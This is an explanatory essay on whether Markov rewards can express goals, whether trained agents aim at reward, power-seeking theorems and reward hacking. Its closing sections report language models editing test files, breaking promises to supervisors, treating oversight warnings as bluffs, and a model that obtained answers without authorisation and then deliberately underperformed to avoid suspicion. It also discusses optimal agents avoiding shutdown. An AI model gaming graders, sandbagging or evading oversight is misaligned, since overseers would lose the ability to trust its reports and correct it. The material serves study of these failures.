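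They then give five axioms that characterise the preferences a Markov reward can express. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. Below, A ≽ B means A is at least as good as B, and pA + (1 − p)C is a lottery that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

Completeness requires that A ≽ B or B ≽ A for any two lotteries A and B. Suppose a courier firm values both deliveries and its neighbours' sleep but has no view on how to weigh them. It can't say whether a busy, noisy night is better or worse than a slow, quiet one, and it still can't say if the noisy night includes one more delivery. If the firm were indifferent between the two nights, the extra delivery would make the noisy night better, so its preferences are incomplete.

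Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. The goal "do what most of the three managers prefer" can violate it. Suppose the first manager ranks the routes road, ferry, walk; the second ranks them ferry, walk, road; and the third ranks them walk, road, ferry. Then the road beats the ferry, the ferry beats walking, and walking beats the road, each by two votes to one.

Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, never changes their order. A limit on an average can violate this. Suppose an owner wants as many deliveries as possible, provided that complaints average at most 0.5 a day. A fast day has ten deliveries and one complaint, and a slow day has six deliveries and none. The owner prefers the slow day because the fast one exceeds the limit. Now suppose a fair coin toss decides between each of these days and an idle day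 with no deliveries or complaints. The fast option then averages five deliveries and 0.5 complaints, which is within the limit, and the slow option averages three deliveries, so the owner prefers the fast option.

Continuity requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. Goals with absolute priorities violate this condition. Suppose the owner compares the expected number of injuries first and considers deliveries only to break ties. Let A be eleven safe deliveries, B ten safe deliveries, and C a day with an injury. No mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B, because any chance of C makes the mixture worse than B, and with no chance of C the mixture is A, which is better than B. An owner who followed this goal literally would keep a courier at home if driving carried any risk of injury.

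The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, concerns the effect of putting one more transition at the start of a history. Write t·A for transition t followed by A, and ~ for "equally good". For every transition t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

[1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·A) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] B ~ [1/(1 + γ(t))] (t·B) + [γ(t)/(1 + γ(t))] A.

This is easier to read if we give each lottery a numerical utility u. The condition then becomes

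u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [ u(A) − u(B) ].

The axiom allows starting with t to shrink the difference between two futures, but only by a factor that depends on t alone. The owner who wants a different route each way violates it. This owner prefers to return by ferry after going by road, and by road after going by ferry, so the ranking of the futures depends on the past.

### From axioms to rewards

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies the first four axioms if and only if it ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility u. One can turn any such utility into a reward by paying the agent for each change in it:

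r(t; h) = u(h followed by t) − u(h),

where h is the history so far. These payments add up to the utility of the whole history, minus that of the empty one. The reward hypothesis would therefore hold with only four axioms if the reward could depend on everything that has happened.

Suppose a courier's goal is to try both the road and the ferry at least once, and the utility is 0 until it has done so and 1 afterwards. A ferry trip then earns a reward of 1 if the courier has already taken the road but not the ferry, and 0 otherwise, so the same action in the same place can earn different rewards depending on its earlier trips. In general, computing such a reward may require a complete record of the past, which a limited agent or observer may be unable to keep.

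The fifth axiom removes this dependence. Set the utility of the empty history to 0, and take A to be any history h and B to be the empty one. The condition above becomes

u(t·h) = u(t) + γ(t) u(h).

If we call u(t) the reward r(t) and apply the formula repeatedly, the utility of a history is

r(t₁) + γ(t₁) r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂) r(t₃) + …

This is the usual return, except that the discount factor may vary between transitions. Bowling and colleagues show in their Markov reward theorem that such a reward and discount exist if and only if the preference satisfies all five axioms. They also provide a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

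Some Markov reward expresses any goal that satisfies the five axioms. Because the theorem is an "if and only if" result, anyone who writes down a Markov reward also accepts all five axioms, whether or not they suit the goal. Using a fixed discount factor adds the requirement that γ(t) be the same for every transition.

The theorem also gives a way to find the discount factor by asking questions. Suppose the courier's owner is indifferent between one road trip for certain and a gamble that gives two road trips with probability p and nothing otherwise. Then two trips are worth 1/p times as much as one, so γ = 1/p − 1. For example, if p is about 0.526, two trips are worth 1.9 times as much as one, and γ = 0.9.

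Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use a simpler condition called memorylessness, which requires that A ≽ B exactly when t·A ≽ t·B. It leads to the same formula, but the factor γ(t) can be any positive number. A factor of 2, for instance, means the action doubles the worth of everything after it. A stronger axiom fixes the factor at 1 and gives a plain sum of rewards. An even stronger axiom applies when only the result matters, as in chess but not in gymnastics. Under that axiom, a history's utility is a number for its final state minus a number for its first state.

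### Should a goal satisfy independence?

People often violate independence. In an example by the economist Maurice Allais, many prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the certain $1 million to also prefer the 11% chance of $1 million. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan cite this paradox as evidence that the axiom excludes some goals involving risk.

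Bowling and colleagues reply that how people behave is a separate matter from how they would state their goals. They also defend a consequence of independence that is harder to reject, that the best way to continue from some point shouldn't depend on what might have happened instead. The limit on complaints violates this principle. Before the coin toss, the owner accepts a plan to have a fast day if the coin lands heads and an idle day if it lands tails. Once it lands heads, a fast day is certain to bring one complaint, so the owner wants to switch to a slow day.

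How serious this is depends on what the limit means. If the owner has a thousand couriers and a licence that caps the average number of complaints, letting half of them work fast isn't odd, and none of them has a reason to change plans after the toss. If the owner means that no day should have too many complaints, the limit should apply to each history separately, and then it doesn't have to violate independence.

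### Risk, several objectives and possibilities

In an example from Bowling and colleagues, a coin toss gives an agent a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent then chooses to receive 0 or 1 more. It wants a high average total but dislikes variance. Always taking 1 gives a total of 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of what the coin gave always makes the total 1. If the agent weights variance more than twice as heavily as the mean, the second plan is better, but an agent that can't remember the toss can't follow that plan.

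They trace the problem to the fifth axiom and say that adding the toss to the state solves it. One can then express the best policy by rewarding the opposite choice, but not the whole ranking, because subtracting the variance from the mean also violates independence. Suppose the penalty is 1 per unit of variance. A certain return of 10 is better than a certain return of 9. But if each is mixed equally with a return of 0, the mixture with 10 scores 5 − 25 = −20 and the mixture with 9 scores 4.5 − 20.25 = −15.75, so the mixture with 9 ranks higher.

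A more reasonable kind of caution gives each extra unit of return less weight than the one before, for example by maximising the expected logarithm of the return. This satisfies the first four axioms, but Skalse and Abate prove that no Markov reward expresses it when γ is at least 0.5 and every sequence of states and actions counts as possible. If two Markov rewards rank all these sequences in the same order, the return from one is a positive multiple of the return from the other, plus a constant.

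This is because different action sequences can have the same return. Suppose three actions have rewards of 0, ½ and 1, and γ = 0.9. Always taking the middle action gives a return of 5, and so does some sequence of the other two. A new reward that ranks sequences in the same order must preserve this tie. If it keeps 0 and 1 for the outer actions, the mixed sequence is still worth 5, so the middle action must still earn ½. Raising the middle reward to 0.7 to express caution, for example, would break the tie and change the ranking.

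In a particular environment, many sequences are impossible, so the designer may have more freedom in choosing rewards. For example, if the agent is rewarded only once, at the end of the task, the designer can replace each possible reward with its logarithm. Skalse and Abate respond that adjusting rewards to an environment takes detailed knowledge of it, and that the adjusted rewards may fail in other environments.

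They also study agents with several rewards, where a criterion for combining the rewards can be expressed as one Markov reward only if it amounts to a weighted sum. Suppose a courier serves one of two villages on each trip, and its owner wants to maximise the return of the worse-served village. With a reward of 1 per trip and γ = 0.9, choosing a village at random with equal probability gives each an expected return of 5, while always serving the same village gives it 10 and the other 0. Maximising a weighted sum with unequal weights means always serving the village with the larger weight. With equal weights, every policy ties, including those that never serve one of the villages.

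This standard is strict because a single reward must rank all policies correctly. A reward that fails it can sometimes still give the right optimal policy. For the owner who puts injuries before deliveries, a large enough penalty per injury gives an acceptable optimum in any given finite MDP, because there are only finitely many deterministic policies to compare. The reward will still rank some other policies in the wrong order.

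Skalse and Abate call a third group of goals modal, because they concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a courier can satisfy the goal "always be able to get back to the depot" without ever going back. In a known environment, the designer can penalise every state from which the depot is out of reach, but the designer has to list those states, and a landslide would make the list wrong. Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from trivial cases, no ordinary reward expresses a modal goal in every environment. Modal goals are useful when an agent trains in a simulator, because staying away from states that are close to danger leaves a margin for the simulator's errors.

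### Ways to express more

The simplest remedy is to add memory to the state. For the courier between two towns, the state can include the last route taken. A reward of 1 each time the courier switches routes then expresses the owner's goal. If the courier starts with no previous trip, both acceptable policies have an expected return of 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, and both unacceptable ones have an expected return of 0.

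Including the whole history in the state would make the number of states very large, but most goals depend on only a little of the past. Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed reward machines, which Skalse and Abate describe as adding an automaton to the reward function. The automaton tracks which stage the task has reached. For a courier that has to try both routes, four stages are enough, however long the history gets: neither route tried, only the road tried, only the ferry tried, and both tried.

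Goals that involve risk need a running total of the agent's return. Bernardo Ávila Pires and colleagues (2025) study "stock-augmented" decisions, in which the agent's state includes this total. Abel and Ho (2026) write in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that this makes it possible to express goals such as keeping the return within a given range.

Suppose the courier must earn at least 4 in three trips, without discounting. The road pays 1 and the ferry pays 2 or 0. If the courier decides all three routes in advance, its best chance of success is ½. If it keeps a running total, it can take the ferry first and, if that pays 2, take the road twice to reach 4 for certain. If the ferry pays 0, it has to take the ferry twice more and succeeds with probability ¼. This raises its overall chance to ½ + ½ × ¼ = ⅝. A reward of 1 at the end for a total of 4 or more expresses this goal, and this reward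 is Markov once the state includes the total and the number of trips left.

Another option is to keep several rewards and set a threshold for each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) applies this to the task of taking each action in exactly one state. In the two-town version, one reward gives 1 for each ferry trip and the other gives −1. With γ = 0.9 and thresholds of 2 and −8, the discounted number of ferry trips must lie between 2 and 8. It is about 4.7 and 5.3 for the acceptable policies, and 0 and 10 for the unacceptable ones.

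Miura proves that this method can separate any group of acceptable deterministic policies from the unacceptable ones, as long as no policy in one group has the same visit frequencies as a policy in the other. It may need as many rewards as there are unacceptable policies. The guarantee covers only the policies in these two groups. For example, a courier that tosses a coin before every trip is in neither group. It scores 5 and passes both thresholds, although half the time it comes back the way it went out.

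Skalse and Abate outline, but haven't implemented, a method for modal goals. While learning its main task, the agent also learns the optimal value of a side task, such as getting back to the depot. The main reward depends on this value, so the reward falls when the agent enters a state with no way back, and the designer doesn't have to list such states.

### Is reward enough?

In 2021 David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Sutton proposed that "reward is enough". In the passage that Bowling and colleagues quote, they say that "intelligence, and all of its associated abilities" can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, to earn the most from deliveries in a real city, a courier would have to recognise streets, predict traffic and talk to customers, so maximising a simple reward could require many abilities. The thesis doesn't require every goal to have a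 matching reward, because one sufficiently demanding reward might be enough.

Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that a single reward is not enough. Skalse and Abate summarise the reply as saying that several separate rewards can capture important aspects of intelligence that one cannot. Vamplew and colleagues rely on biological evidence and on arguments about feasibility and safety, whereas Skalse and Abate rely on proofs. These proofs only partly support the reply. They show that some goals can't be expressed by a single reward, so a very able agent could still be making the wrong trade-off between, say, speed and safety. They don't show that an agent trained on one reward will lack some ability.

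Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan mainly object to completeness. They draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that some things can be compared only in a particular respect. A stick can be longer or heavier than a billiard ball, but it can't simply be "greater". Likewise, there may be no common measure for a walk on the beach and a breakfast, or for happiness and justice, but a reward function always supplies one.

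An agent can choose between options without comparing them, even if, as a defender can argue, it has to do something and whatever it does amounts to a choice. The firm that couldn't weigh deliveries against sleep can still pick a schedule. If its designer turns that pick into numbers, those numbers will also determine the choice in many other cases on which the firm had no view. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan want designers to know what they are assuming and to consider other ways of describing goals, but they don't propose giving up rewards.

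Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things violate two of the axioms, completeness and independence. Completeness fails because evolution produces organisms for different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and nothing ranks one above the other. Independence fails because many drives act as limits. For example, an animal may gather as much food as it can while keeping its risk of death below a set level, a constraint of the same kind as the cap on complaints.

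The argument about niches is the weaker of the two. It shows that evolution has no single ranking of organisms, but the axiom is about the preferences behind one goal, and a grasshopper's preferences could be complete even if nobody can rank it against grass. The argument about drives works only if the limit applies to a probability or an average. If an animal dies whenever its temperature passes a certain point, an ordinary reward that stops when the animal dies can express this. Hamidi and Deacon accept that having many drives isn't a problem in itself, since a fixed formula can combine them into one number. They also cite experiments in which agents with several competing parts did better in changing environments than agents with a single reward. That may show that separate rewards are easier to learn from, but a single reward could still express the overall goal.

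Abel and Ho instead treat reward as a notation. Just as a word has meaning only within a language, a reward of 7 has meaning only in combination with the other rewards and a rule for adding them up. Its meaning is the preference between policies that this combination produces. Two different reward functions can therefore mean the same thing. Abel and Ho compare potential-based shaping to rewriting "Rex chased the cat" as "the cat was chased by Rex".

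On this view, one can judge any notation by what it can express and how easy it is to use. Markov rewards can express less than some alternatives but are convenient to compute with. Logical formulas are easier to combine, so "run the marathon" and "avoid injury" can become one goal. Abel and Ho stress that one has to combine the goals before working out the behaviour. If a rat averages its best path to a large cheese via one small cheese with its best path via another, it may miss both small cheeses. Abel and Ho don't say whether the reward hypothesis is true, but their account explains why people who mean different things by "goal" reach different answers.

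### Testing a proposed reward

These results suggest a way to check a reward before training an agent on it. Suppose the courier's owner proposes a reward of 1 for each delivery and −5 for each complaint.

1. Describe the goal without using the reward. List some acceptable and unacceptable policies, or pairs of histories with the better one marked. Include bad and mediocre behaviour, because the agent may never find the optimum.

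2. Ask whether the past ever changes which future is better. If it does, add the relevant fact to the state, such as the last route taken or the total earned so far. One quick check is to take two acceptable policies and swap their actions in a single state. If the result is unacceptable, the state probably leaves something out.

3. Check the trade-offs. Under the proposed reward, five extra deliveries make up for one complaint, and a 1% chance of a complaint costs as much as a twentieth of a delivery. If the owner rejects these figures, try others. If no figure seems right, the goal may contain an absolute priority, a limit on an average or values that the owner can't compare, and several rewards with thresholds may suit it better.

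4. Calculate the returns and compare them with the list. In a small, known environment, one can also find out whether any reward would work. Abel and colleagues do this with a linear program. It looks for rewards that make all acceptable policies equally good and better, by as wide a margin as possible, than every policy that differs from one of them in a single state. For the courier between two towns, with no memory in its state, the widest possible margin is zero, so no reward works. The calculation takes polynomial time.

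5. Repeat the comparison in every environment where the agent may have to work, for example with the road closed. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that suits them all.

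## In what sense the agent aims at maximum return

People often say that the goal of a reinforcement learning agent is to maximise its expected return. This can describe how a designer ranks policies, the signal that shapes a policy during training, or what the trained agent itself is trying to do.

| Reading | What it concerns | A claim about the courier under this reading |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | How the designer ranks policies | "Road and return" is optimal |
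| Training signal | How experience changes the policy | A reward of 1 for a road trip makes later road trips more likely |
| Aim | Why the agent acts as it does | If the courier learned that walking now paid more, it would walk |

Suppose three couriers all take the road and return from the outpost. An engineer wrote the first courier's policy by hand. The second learned its policy by trial and error, and then its designer switched off the learning. The third stores the table of rewards and runs value iteration before each trip. All three are optimal by the designer's standard. Now the owner raises the reward for walking to 2 and enters the new figure in the third courier's table. That courier starts to walk, while the other two keep taking the road. If the second courier were still learning, it would switch too, but only after it had tried walking.

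The theorems about the existence, number and shortfall of optimal policies apply to all three couriers, because they concern only the standard for judging policies. We can't infer from them which courier, if any, aims at return. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes goals as target states from goals as success metrics, and notes that after training ends, an agent still acts but no longer learns. An agent that never stops learning, such as a person, does both at once, which makes them easier to confuse.

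Training can also produce an aim that merely coincides with reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing agent that received a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin.

### Turner's argument

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reward is not the optimisation target of a trained agent. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) summarises the point: reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the network will pursue reward in new situations.

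In Turner's main example, a person presses a button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to it, such as recognising rubbish and grasping it. Later the agent works out that the button changes its behaviour. Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, since thoughts about the button never led to a press. An agent that cares about clearing rubbish even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would turn the agent into one that cares about pressing buttons.

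Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward doesn't show that the agent aims at reward, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes with reward. If an agent receives a reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours reaching the goal and reaching red objects as much as getting reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most of what people want is something else.

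He doesn't think theorems that guarantee convergence to an optimal policy settle the matter either. They require the agent to try every action, and a real agent that did so would soon destroy itself.

He confined the argument to policy gradient methods without planning, and he set a demanding standard for refuting it. By his definition, a "reward optimiser" reliably chooses getting the reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting the reward.

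### Replies to Turner

Some critics answer that reward nearly always differs from the intended task at some point in training. Suppose the courier's scanner malfunctions on one day in a hundred, and on those days scanning a parcel twice earns 1.5 without a delivery. A courier that only delivers earns 1 a day, while one that works out what the scanner will count, and acts on that, averages 1.005. The advantage is tiny, but every further round of training can add to it. Turner's defenders respond that the courier must first discover the trick by chance, and that by then it may already have settled habits or aims of its own.

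Others thought he was right but the point wasn't new. Evan Hubinger and colleagues had already argued in a 2019 paper that a trained network might pursue an objective different from the one used to train it. On this view, distinguishing the learning algorithm's target from the trained policy's target resolves much of the dispute. Another reply is that the answer depends on the type of agent. The courier that runs value iteration on its reward table, for example, clearly does optimise reward.

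An objection about language models partly changed Turner's mind. He had assumed that an agent would form its aims before it had any idea of reward, so training could hardly reinforce reward-directed thinking early on. But a language model is trained on text about rewards and graders before its reinforcement learning begins. In 2025 Turner withdrew that step of the argument and said he considered reward optimisation more likely than he had in 2022, though he still predicted that ordinary reinforcement learning would not produce it spontaneously.

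He also objected to treating every case of "reward hacking" as a counterexample. A model that writes the expected test answers directly into its code has found an unintended solution to its task, but this doesn't show that it values the reward signal. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a model step by step towards rewriting its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

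Turner's argument shows that the definition of reinforcement learning doesn't imply that a trained agent aims at reward. Whether a particular model does is an empirical question, and the reasons Turner gave in 2022 for thinking it would not are weakest for the models that now matter most.

### Testing whether language models pursue reward

A model that does what its grader rewards behaves the same as one that does what its developers want, as long as those are the same thing. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tell the two apart by changing what a model believes. They train two copies of it on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader rewards one coding style and some other party, such as users, prefers the opposite. The other copy's documents swap the two styles. If each copy then writes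 code in the style its grader supposedly rewards, the grader is influencing them more than the other party.

The opposing party is necessary because a model given information only about the grader might reasonably infer that users share the grader's taste. The documents also never describe how AI models behave, so the copies can't simply imitate that behavior.

The researchers tested the method on three models, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. It correctly identified the models trained to please the grader and the leadership. In three of four coding tests, it showed the model trained to please users slightly favouring the grader, which the researchers attributed to weak training of that model.

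They then examined four checkpoints, or saved versions, from the reinforcement learning run behind OpenAI's o3 model, without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the grader's influence grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether it was set against the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictitious European law. When the grader wasn't involved, the balance between the other parties changed comparatively little.

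In a further experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool it needed to finish its task. The documents described a grader that rewarded either finishing the task or being honest, and a leadership that wanted the other. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
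|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by almost 70. But when they believed that the grader valued honesty, the late checkpoint kept its promise more often than the early one, so it wasn't simply more dishonest.

These results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks, and the method worked reliably only after many rounds of adjustments to the documents. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. But some evidence from inside other models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training, so that model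 was using the representation to earn reward.

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simpler test, in which a hint that an odd number will earn a reward conflicts with the instructions. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released version. It didn't follow the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward", but did when the hint was written in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. Warning the model that a person would review its reasoning made it follow the hint less often but didn't stop it entirely, and in some runs the model concluded that the warning was a bluff.

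None of this shows that reward is these models' ultimate goal, because a model might seek a good grade either for its own sake or to keep its developers from changing it. The measure used by Højmark and colleagues counts both. In the discussion of the toy environment, one participant argues that a model with a hidden long-term plan would be unlikely to exploit such an obvious hint, because doing so would expose it. The reply is that such behaviour has rarely had serious consequences for a model, so even a scheming model might take the risk.

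The models' written reasoning doesn't resolve this. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that by the end of this kind of training, reasoning about graders had become so elaborate that it was sometimes hard to tell whether a model thought it was being tested. A model can also think about a grader without cheating it. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critique of OpenAI's work, quotes OpenAI's statement that successful reward hacking stayed very low across the training environments.

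The evidence so far supports a limited version of the third reading. Some models trained by reinforcement learning act partly on their beliefs about what a grader rewards, and more training can strengthen this tendency. Its strength varies with the task, and no experiment here shows a model passing Turner's test, which requires choosing reward over the task for reward's own sake.

### Do optimal policies seek power?

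The three readings also matter for how far theorems about optimal policies apply to real agents. The best-known dispute is about power.

Suppose a courier has to settle permanently in one of three depots or in a storeroom where its owner switches it off. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 3, 2, 1 and 0 per step to these four places. The storeroom has the highest reward in 6 of them and a depot in the other 18. A courier that maximises average reward therefore avoids being switched off in three quarters of the cases, although nobody gave it a reward for staying on.

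*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* proves general results of this kind. Any reward function over the states of a finite MDP can have its rewards shuffled among those states. If the agent can reach several states in which it can remain for ever, then for any given state, at least half of all possible shuffles allow the agent to maximise its average reward by ending up somewhere else. Being switched off is usually a single state that the agent cannot leave, so optimal policies tend to avoid it.

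The paper measures an agent's power in state s as

(1 − γ)/γ × E[ V*(s) − R(s) ],

where R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s) is the optimal value, and the average is over many possible reward functions. If the reward of each state is an independent random number between 0 and 1, all equally likely, the courier's power in the storeroom is ½. In a depot from which it can move freely between all three, its power is ¾, the average of the largest of three such numbers. "Power" here means the ability to do well under many different rewards.

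Three objections concern how the theorem is applied. First, trained agents are seldom optimal, as the paper concedes. Second, "most reward functions" in the theorem means most shuffled versions of a reward function, whereas designers choose rewards for a purpose. A designer who wants the courier to accept being switched off can give the storeroom the highest reward. The paper acknowledges this too, but adds that such rewards may be hard to specify. Third, if Turner is right about reward, even a highly trained agent may not be pursuing the reward function the theorem applies to.

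Turner and Tadepalli respond to the first objection by dropping the assumption of optimality. They consider any decision rule with an adjustable input θ, such as a reward function, and two sets of outcomes, A and B. The rule is retargetable from A to B if, whenever some θ makes A more likely than B, shuffling θ can make B more likely than A. Suppose n different shuffles each do this for every θ that favours A, and no two of the resulting inputs are the same. Each input that favours A can then be matched with n separate inputs that favour B, so among the shuffled versions of any θ, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

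The courier's choice of a place to settle shows how little this depends on maximising. Suppose it chooses at random among all places with a reward of at least 2. In half of the 24 orders, the storeroom's reward is below 2 and the courier settles at a depot. In the other half, the storeroom and one depot both qualify and are equally likely to be chosen. Averaged over all the orders, the chance of ending up in the storeroom is ¼, the same as for the maximiser. Any rule based only on the rewards gives the same average, because it treats the four places alike.

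The result depends on which options one counts. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player can start with any of five actions. Suppose that every action except climbing down a ladder is fatal. If shuffling the rewards redirects only the first action, the player tends to choose one of the four fatal actions. If it redirects where the player ends up much later, the player tends to climb down, because a living player can reach far more outcomes.

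Changing the reward can retarget a learning algorithm only if the algorithm is also good enough to respond. DQN, an early algorithm, never got out of the first room, so no reward placed elsewhere could have drawn it out. An algorithm that explores further will leave the room once a sword in another room is worth more than the key in this one. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, and so more inclined to seek power.

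Their extension answers the objection about optimality by newly assuming that shuffling the reward redirects what training produces. They can check this for simple rules and for parts of the game. For advanced agents, they describe it as speculation that different rewards would instil different internal goals. The extension also doesn't answer the second objection. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction". That is a claim about the agents people will build, and a count of possible rewards can't support it without an account of which rewards and aims are likely.

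### How the two gaps add up

An agent can fall short of its owner's goal because its reward doesn't match that goal, because its policy isn't optimal for that reward, or both. If some reward could express the goal exactly, one can bound the combined loss.

Let w(s, a) be the true worth of an action to the owner and r(s, a) the reward that the agent receives. If the two never differ by more than δ, then every policy's expected return under r is within δ/(1 − γ) of its expected return under w.

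Now let π be ε-optimal for the reward, and let μ be the policy that is truly best. Write V_w and V_r for the values under the true worth and under the reward. Then

V_w(μ) ≤ V_r(μ) + δ/(1 − γ)
≤ V_r(π) + ε + δ/(1 − γ)
≤ V_w(π) + ε + 2δ/(1 − γ).

The first and last steps switch between worth and reward, at a cost of δ/(1 − γ) each time. The middle step holds because μ's return can't exceed π's by more than ε. The loss in true worth is therefore at most

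ε + 2δ/(1 − γ).

With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, this comes to 0.5 + 1 = 1.5.

A courier can lose exactly that much. Suppose the road is truly worth 1 per trip but earns a reward of 0.95, while a footpath is truly worth 0.85 but earns 0.9. Both rewards are off by 0.05. Always taking the footpath gives a return of 9, compared with 9.5 for the road, so that policy is 0.5-optimal. Its true value is 8.5, which is 1.5 less than the road's 10.

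More training can reduce ε, but reducing δ requires a better reward. In this example, a reward error of 5% of a delivery per step accounts for two thirds of the possible loss, and with γ = 0.99 its contribution to the bound would grow from 1 to 10. The bound also holds only if δ covers every action in every state, including actions the designer never thought of.

### When more optimisation does harm

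Suppose the owner measures deliveries by counting scans. The courier discovers that it can stay at the depot and rescan an old parcel, which earns a reward of 1.5 per step but delivers nothing. Rescanning for ever has a return of 15, compared with 10 for taking the road, which delivers on every trip. The reward-optimal policy is therefore worthless to the owner, and a courier that never found the rescan action would have served the owner perfectly.

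Here δ is 1.5, so the bound on the loss is 30, although the largest possible loss is 10. A bound based on the largest error is of little use when even one action has a badly wrong reward.

Optimisation can help at first and do harm later. Suppose the courier starts with a reference policy that idles half the time, takes the road 49% of the time and rescans 1% of the time. Idling earns nothing. Its designer trains it with a KL penalty of strength β and gradually weakens the penalty. The earlier formula for the optimum under such a penalty gives these figures:

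| Penalty strength β | Expected return | True value |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 5.1 | 4.9 |
| 1/2 | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| 1/4 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| 1/8 | 12.6 | 4.7 |
| 1/16 | 14.9 | 0.2 |

The courier first learns not to idle, which raises the values in both columns. After that, most of the remaining gain in reward comes from rescanning, but someone who saw only the middle column would have no reason to stop.

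In *Reward Learning*, Benjamin Van Roy (2025) calls it "reward hacking" when an agent optimises an inaccurate specification. He compares this kind of failure to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and then turned his food and his daughter to gold too.

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022), Skalse and colleagues ask when a search that keeps improving a proxy reward could make behaviour worse, even if it never reaches the proxy's optimum. They call a proxy unhackable if a policy change that raises its expected return can never lower the true expected return. This is almost impossible when stochastic policies are allowed, because either the proxy must rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards must treat all policies as equal.

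The reason is that both returns are weighted sums of the same visit frequencies. If the two sums rank policies differently, some small change in the frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other, and any policy that gives every action some probability can be adjusted to produce that change.

A reward can therefore be hackable even if it has the right optimum. Suppose walking earns 0.95 but is truly worth 0.9, every other reward is correct, and there is no rescanning. Taking the road is still the best choice by both reward and true worth. But a courier that always walks earns more reward per day than one that takes the road on 92% of days and idles on the rest (0.95 against 0.92), even though its true worth is lower (0.9 against 0.92). A learner that switched from the mixed policy to always walking would appear to be making progress because its reward would rise, although its true worth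 would fall.

In 2023, Karwowski and colleagues used the polytope of visit frequencies to explain why the true return rises and then falls. Training at first moves in a direction that improves both the proxy return and the true return. When it reaches the boundary of the polytope, it has to turn, and the new direction may raise the proxy return while lowering the true one. They also worked out when to stop training to avoid the fall, but to apply this, the designer needs to know roughly how far the proxy can deviate from the true reward.

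A learned reward can have a small average error on a set of data and still cause a large loss when an agent optimises it. Suppose the reward is right about everything except rescanning, which makes up one in 10,000 of the test examples. Its average error is 0.00015, yet a courier that optimises it loses everything. Lukas Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that, for any given data distribution that covers all actions, a small enough average error guarantees a small loss. But no single error threshold works for every such distribution.

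### Reward hacking in language models

Passing tests is a common proxy for working code. Redwood Research used reinforcement learning to train two language models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, on coding tasks. Any solution that passed the tests earned a reward, however the model had arrived at it, and both models learned to edit the test files.

Højmark and colleagues applied their belief test to these models. In short Python tasks, they measured how far each model shifted towards whichever of two ways of building a list the grader supposedly preferred. This shift rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned test files, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, seems to have learned something broader than one trick. Kimi's smaller change is harder to interpret, because the documents were about OpenAI, which did not develop Kimi.

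They also collect cases from models that weren't trained to cheat. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested in its standard set-up. The model put exploits into its interim submissions to find out about hidden tests. Anthropic described how a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". On tests designed to bring out such behaviour, two o3 checkpoints took final actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of runs. These rates don't measure how often they would do so in ordinary use.

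Cheating of this kind can occur under any of the three readings. Editing a test file earns reward, so training reinforces it whether or not the model thinks about reward. But the Mythos case is hard to explain unless the model considered what a checker would think.

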